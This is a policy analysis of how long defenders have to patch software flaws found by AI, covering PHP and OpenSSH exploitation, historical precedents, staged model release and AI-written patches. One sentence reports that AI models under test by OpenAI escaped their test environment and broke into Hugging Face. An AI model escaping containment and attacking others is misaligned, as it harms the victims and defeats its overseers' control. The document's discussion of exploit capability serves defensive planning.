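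The maintainers and others who knew about the flaws had agreed to keep them secret until Thursday 22 October. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the secret came out two days early. Somebody posted about the flaws anonymously and then deleted the message, but screenshots were already circulating. A security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real, and PHP released the patches on Wednesday, a day early.

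The leak gave attackers a reason to look for the flaws before users had a patch. It helped defenders less than it might have, because most of the practical details in the rumours were wrong, even though the danger they described was real. According to Daubois, the rumours left out the one temporary measure that would have worked.

At least one attacker did not need the leak: Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, reports an attempt on 17 October, three days before the leak and four days before the patches. Widespread attempts began soon after the patches appeared. These attempts did not necessarily succeed, but many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the patch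 and how to tell whether it had worked. With an up-to-date inventory, they would already have known whether they used PHP.

PHP's maintainers could have had a much longer head start. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small group of them had known about the bug since 2024. If they did not realise that it could give an attacker control of a server, they knew about the bug for two years but had no credible warning.

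In November, owners of some Linux systems had only hours to protect them before the first recorded attack. On 5 November the developers of OpenSSH fixed a flaw that let attackers log in to these systems without knowing a password. A researcher had found the flaw using large numbers of AI agents. Markovic (2026) reports in *OpenSSH flaw exploited in the wild just hours after disclosure (CVE-2026-123158)* that the security company Previdian recorded the first attack less than nine hours after the flaw became public. An attacker also gained full control of one of the company's decoy machines.

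By comparison, the Slapper worm arrived 45 days after the OpenSSL patch in 2002, and WannaCry arrived about eight weeks after Microsoft's patch in 2017. The difference overstates how much attacks have sped up, because those were mass outbreaks, whereas Previdian had counted only eight attempts, all from one address. Its founder, Ryan Dewhurst, believes AI is making attackers faster, but he also said this flaw was particularly easy to exploit. The case therefore does not establish how much AI contributed to the speed.

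Few owners, even careful ones, can patch a server within nine hours unless their systems install patches automatically or a hosting company does it for them. At the pace of repairs that Rescorla measured in 2002, about 95 per cent of servers would still have been vulnerable when the first attack came.

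## How far the earlier cases predict what AI head starts will achieve

In most of the earlier cases, defenders had more time than the work required and still finished late. With an AI head start, the work may take longer than the time available even if everyone starts immediately. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined a decade of public records on software flaws. In a sample of 1,417 cases, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. They also cite a finding that patches for programs on company staff computers can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines. Repair and installation together can therefore take more than nine months, compared with a head start of about seven.

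### Six earlier cases compared with AI

An adversary who adapts changes tactics in response to what defenders do, which a calendar date or a hurricane cannot.

| Case | Fixed date | Known remedy | Enforcing intermediary | Adversary who adapts | Lead time against usual completion time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y2K, US agencies | Yes | Yes | No | No | 21–28 years against about 3 |
| SHA-1 website certificates | No | Yes | Browser makers | Yes | 12 years against just over 2 |
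| Windows 10 | Yes, but Microsoft extended some support | Yes | No | Yes | 4 years against about 7½ for Windows 7 |
| New Orleans hurricane plan | No | Yes | No | No | 5 years against 14–20 months |
| WannaCry | No | Yes | No | Yes | 8 weeks against a few days for many general practices |
| Post-quantum encryption | No | Since 2024 | Browser makers, for web traffic | Yes | Unknown, against 3–5 years in the commonest survey answer |
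| Flaws found with AI | No | Only once someone writes each patch | Rarely | Yes | About 7 months against more than 9 |

The completion times are rough. The AI time adds a median repair time to a separately measured installation time, and the Windows 7 time runs until its share levelled off.

WannaCry is the closest match to an AI head start because nobody knew when an attack would come and no outside party could cut off a hospital that ignored the patch. But the hospitals had a finished patch to install, whereas most flaws that AI finds have no patch yet. The SHA-1 case is more encouraging, but browser makers could reject an old certificate, and few companies have similar power over the owner of an unpatched server.

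The six cases differ in several features at once, so they cannot show which feature matters most. The table is more useful as evidence of how much delay a lead time allows. American agencies did most of their Y2K work after about nine-tenths of the lead time had passed, and they still finished. An organisation that let nine-tenths of a seven-month head start pass would have three weeks left.

### The adaptation buffer

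*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), by the policy researcher Helen Toner, introduced the term "adaptation buffer" for the time society has to prepare before a dangerous AI ability becomes widely available. The cost of training the best model keeps rising, but the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip a couple of years later. A government that tried to stop such an ability from ever spreading would have to monitor a growing number of people and would become less effective over time. Toner proposes delaying the spread a little and using that time to make attacks less harmful.

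*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for reducing the harm an AI ability does after it has spread, because controlling its spread becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

Toner's buffer starts when people can clearly forecast an ability, so it can be longer than the head start. Suppose testers can tell in January that a model much better at finding software flaws will exist by July, and an open-weight equivalent appears the following February. The head start is seven months, but the buffer is 13. During the first six months, an organisation cannot search its code with the new model, but it can list its systems, hire staff and turn on automatic updates. Better forecasting therefore lengthens the buffer, as does delaying wide release, and Toner recommends both.

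The argument depends on defenders acting on a forecast, which earlier institutions often failed to do. FEMA and the British government both accepted the forecasts but left much of the work unfinished. Toner acknowledges that the necessary changes may be too hard, or that a new technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, which might leave almost no buffer.

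### Proposals for using early access

In *Beyond Glasswing*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) argue that giving selected organisations early access is not enough. They want governments to choose which defenders to help first, pay for tools that a hospital or water company can run, and send engineers to install them. They compare restricted access to China's Covid-19 controls, which kept the disease out for two years but ended in a wave of deaths because too few elderly people were willing to be vaccinated and because China's vaccine was less potent than Western ones.

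Ee and Kraprayoon assume that many defenders cannot use a powerful model without help, which fits the evidence from small firms and hospitals. Their assumption that governments can supply this help quickly is more doubtful, because they also say that training skilled staff could take years. Much of the help might arrive too late for the present head start, though in time for a later one.

Equal access to AI may still favour attackers, according to *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). A defender has to check all its software, while an attacker needs only one way in. If a thorough search costs $1,000 per program, a company with 3,000 programs must spend $3 million, but an attacker can search ten of them for $10,000. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes, because a failed attack does them little harm, while a defender's faulty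 repair can stop a hospital from working.

CNAS recommends research into AI tools that help defence more than attack. This research would help most if cost and reliability hold defenders back, and less if they lack time to install the repairs. Cost is also less of an obstacle for shared software, because one search for flaws in a widely used program can protect everyone who runs it.

A third plan, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, comes from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies. It recommends that Congress fund repairs at open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities, and it supports a 30-day government review of new frontier models before release. It also proposes security requirements for software the government buys, which would take effect six months after officials set the criteria. Even if officials set the criteria on the first day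 of a seven-month head start, six months would pass before the requirements took effect.

CSIS wants every organisation that uses business software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. Large technology companies may have the staff to do so, but CSIS says less-resourced sectors often lack money, urgency and technical expertise. Its timetable for those sectors therefore depends on Congress acting unusually fast.

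### Is discovery still the difficult part?

Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, argues that defenders are now limited by how fast they can check reports, write patches and install them, rather than by how fast they can find flaws. Giving more people a model that finds flaws may therefore only add to the backlog.

The public records partly support this. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 newly catalogued vulnerabilities from January to October 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The median repair time did not change noticeably, which could mean that software makers expanded their capacity to keep up. But the median covers only fixed flaws, so unaddressed reports do not raise it. In the latest six weeks the median was 148 days, based on only 28 cases.

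How a report reaches maintainers seems to greatly affect whether they fix the flaw. Google's Big Sleep programme had sent out 87 selected reports by October 2026, and maintainers had fixed 82 of them. They had fixed 25 per cent of the reports that Anthropic's outside firms had checked, and only 5 per cent of those Anthropic sent directly. Low fix rates predate AI. Between 2019 and 2023, Linux developers fixed 26 per cent of the thousands of reports from syzbot, an automatic testing system, within 90 days. These programmes covered different software and flaws of different severity, so checking reports first may explain only part of the difference.

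Restricted models may also have no abilities that attackers' models lack. Aspen Digital notes that the security researcher Niels Provos reproduced findings from Mythos using publicly sold Claude models and a harness, the software that lets a model run code and use other tools. The security company Aisle says it has matched some of Mythos's results with open models. If attackers could already do this in April, the real head start was much shorter than seven months. However, finding a flaw again is easier than finding it first, because the searcher knows there is a flaw to find.

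Anthropic's comparison, which Lbath and colleagues cite, is better evidence. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on browser software in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. The difference could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 came out in August, so the head start in this skill lasted only about four months.

Organisations without early access gain nothing until a patch reaches them, and the patch may help attackers before then by revealing the flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon finding that organisations had fully repaired only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. According to Aspen Digital, the median time for a full repair has risen from 32 to 43 days.

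Restrictions can also leave a defender without help during an attack. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When Hugging Face investigated, the safeguards on commercial models blocked its requests for forensic analysis, so it ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own computers.

### Patches written by AI

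The earlier cases could mislead us because AI can also write, test and help install repairs. Y2K is a partial precedent, since automatic tools made repairs much cheaper. But agencies still had to test the repaired systems and put them back into use, which lagged well behind rewriting the code.

Patch the Planet, a programme run by OpenAI and the security company Trail of Bits, offers repairs to outside maintainers. An engineer spends a week on a project, uses AI to look for flaws, checks the results and writes patches. By early November 2026, Trail of Bits had reported 2,055 issues in 72 codebases and written patches for 679 of them. Maintainers had accepted 472 of the patches, about 70 per cent, and the other 207 were still open. The count has no category for rejected patches, so the acceptance rate could be lower.

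Maintainers' comments on the programme's website are very favourable, but its organisers chose them. One maintainer wrote that the patches needed only minor changes. Two-thirds of the issues had no patch yet, even though the engineers were using some of OpenAI's most capable security models. Maintainers had fixed 23 per cent of all the issues, slightly less than the share for Anthropic's checked reports. Offering patches has therefore not produced an obviously higher repair rate, though the two sets of reports may differ in age and difficulty.

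Older agents did worse. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) examined 675 security-related changes that AI agents had proposed by August 2025. Maintainers accepted 52 per cent and closed 32 per cent without accepting them. An automatic scanner flagged at least one new weakness in 15 per cent of the proposals, although some of its alerts were probably false.

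*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), which studied changes of all kinds, found that 3.3 per cent of changes by AI agents later needed a confirmed further fix, compared with 2.1 per cent of changes by people. The data end in June 2025, and today's agents are much more capable, so these rates are probably out of date.

Large projects may accept fewer AI changes than small ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) found that maintainers accepted 64 per cent of AI-written speed improvements at small projects and 44 per cent at large ones. These were not security repairs, but if the same pattern holds for security repairs, widely used software may benefit least.

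An accepted patch may still not work. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) reports that a new repair agent, Kumushi, and a leading commercial agent did about equally well in automated checks on 178 vulnerabilities. Experts who examined the patches found that Kumushi's fixed the underlying cause more often. A patch that only stops the reported attack may leave another way to exploit the same flaw.

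The best results come from companies repairing their own software. OpenAI mobilised more than 250 people to search its systems, and AI wrote all the patches. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* reports that the company later had to undo only 0.53 per cent of the fixes. This figure measures how often fixes caused trouble, not how often they failed to remove a flaw. Even OpenAI, which controls its own systems, found that some patches in its code had not reached all its machines.

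How much AI would help volunteer maintainers depends on how they spend their time. Suppose a repair takes a maintainer ten hours, and a good AI patch reduces this to two hours of review. Maintainers could then repair five times as many flaws, raising the rate for Anthropic's open-source reports from 98 a month to 490, which is still fewer than the 645 reports arriving each month. But if Anthropic fails to count half of all fixes and most of its unchecked reports are false, maintainers would repair about 985 flaws a month while about 350 real ones arrived, and they would clear the backlog in a little over two months. Whether AI would clear the backlog or only slow its growth therefore depends on numbers that nobody has measured well.

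The past is a poor guide to how fast a company can now repair code it owns, but a better guide to how fast hospitals and small firms can fix their systems, because they must still wait for other people's patches and then install them without interrupting their work.

### Lengthening the head start

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, writes that the pause is meant to let safety measures keep up with development. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) reports that the company had also delayed initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

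These measures affect the head start differently. Suppose selected defenders get a model in January and anyone can download an equivalent in August. Keeping the first model from the public until April gives attackers three fewer months to get around its safeguards, but it delays the downloadable model only if that model's developers were relying on the first model's answers to train it, a practice called distillation.

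Delaying the first model's training by six weeks could shorten the head start. Defenders would get the model in mid-February, and if other developers kept to their own schedules, attackers would still get an equivalent in August. However, the delay would give maintainers more time to deal with existing reports before the next model found more flaws, and would give Anthropic time to improve its security. It would be more useful if other companies also slowed down. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on them to do so in September. In November he called for laws to slow development.

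Ee and Kraprayoon point out that staged release delays benefits, makes a developer's claims harder to check and divides organisations into those with access and those without.

### Using the time better

Paying for repairs may be a cheaper way to gain time than delaying a model. At Patch the Planet's rate of one engineer-week per project, 23 engineers could use a 30-week head start to visit all 680 projects that had received Anthropic's reports. Writing all the patches might take three times as many engineers, since the programme has so far written patches for only a third of its issues, but about 70 engineers is still a small number for the software industry. The maintainers would also need paid time to review the work, and Lbath and colleagues advise funders to spend more on review and patches than on finding further flaws.

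Sorting flaws more accurately by severity would also help. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's and maintainers' severity ratings for the same flaws. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them as high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A maintainer who followed Claude's ratings would treat almost all of them as urgent.

Automatic updates shorten the last stage. In one study that Lbath and colleagues cite, silent updates reached half of the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 days when users had to act. Saving two weeks is worthwhile, but attackers sometimes need only hours. Updates can also go wrong. Ee and Kraprayoon cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024.

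Some defences work before anyone finds a particular flaw. Certain programming languages, for example, prevent common mistakes in how a program uses memory. As Google moved Android towards these languages, such mistakes fell from 76 per cent of the system's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20 per cent in 2025. Lbath and colleagues consider this the best-supported defence they reviewed. The decline took six years, so organisations need to start switching well before the next powerful model appears.

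Binding dates could help shorten the delay before work starts, although the evidence on their effect is hard to interpret. A new CISA directive, BOD 26-04, requires federal civilian agencies to prioritize flaws that are exposed to attackers, already being exploited, easy to exploit automatically or especially damaging. Because nobody knows when a head start will end, officials would have to choose a date, as browser makers did for SHA-1, and it would be safer to assume the head start will last four months than seven.

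### Biological misuse

AI could also help people make biological weapons. Amodei wants mandatory testing for this risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Toner thought in 2025 that the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known disease agents. Ee and Kraprayoon expect adaptation to be a similar problem in biology, though its speed may differ.

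The main difference is that the remedies are physical. A patch costs almost nothing to copy, but somebody has to make and deliver every mask and dose of vaccine. Suppose a country wants a billion masks and its factories can make 50 million a month. It would need 20 months, and after a seven-month head start it would have 350 million. Those would protect many health workers, but the country would still have 650 million masks to make.

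Some features of biology favour defenders. Someone who learns from a model how to make a virus still needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse suspicious requests, much as browser makers refused old certificates. A buyer could still look for a supplier that does not screen orders. Masks also work against many airborne diseases, so a government can stockpile them without knowing which disease an attacker would choose.

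Early access to a model is therefore less useful against biological attacks than an early forecast. Toner's suggestions include disease monitoring, vaccines that protect against many strains and factories that can expand production quickly, all of which could take years. In the three years between Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19, Britain did not finish acting on most of the exercise's lessons. A government that starts this work only when a dangerous model appears is unlikely to finish within a head start of four to seven months.
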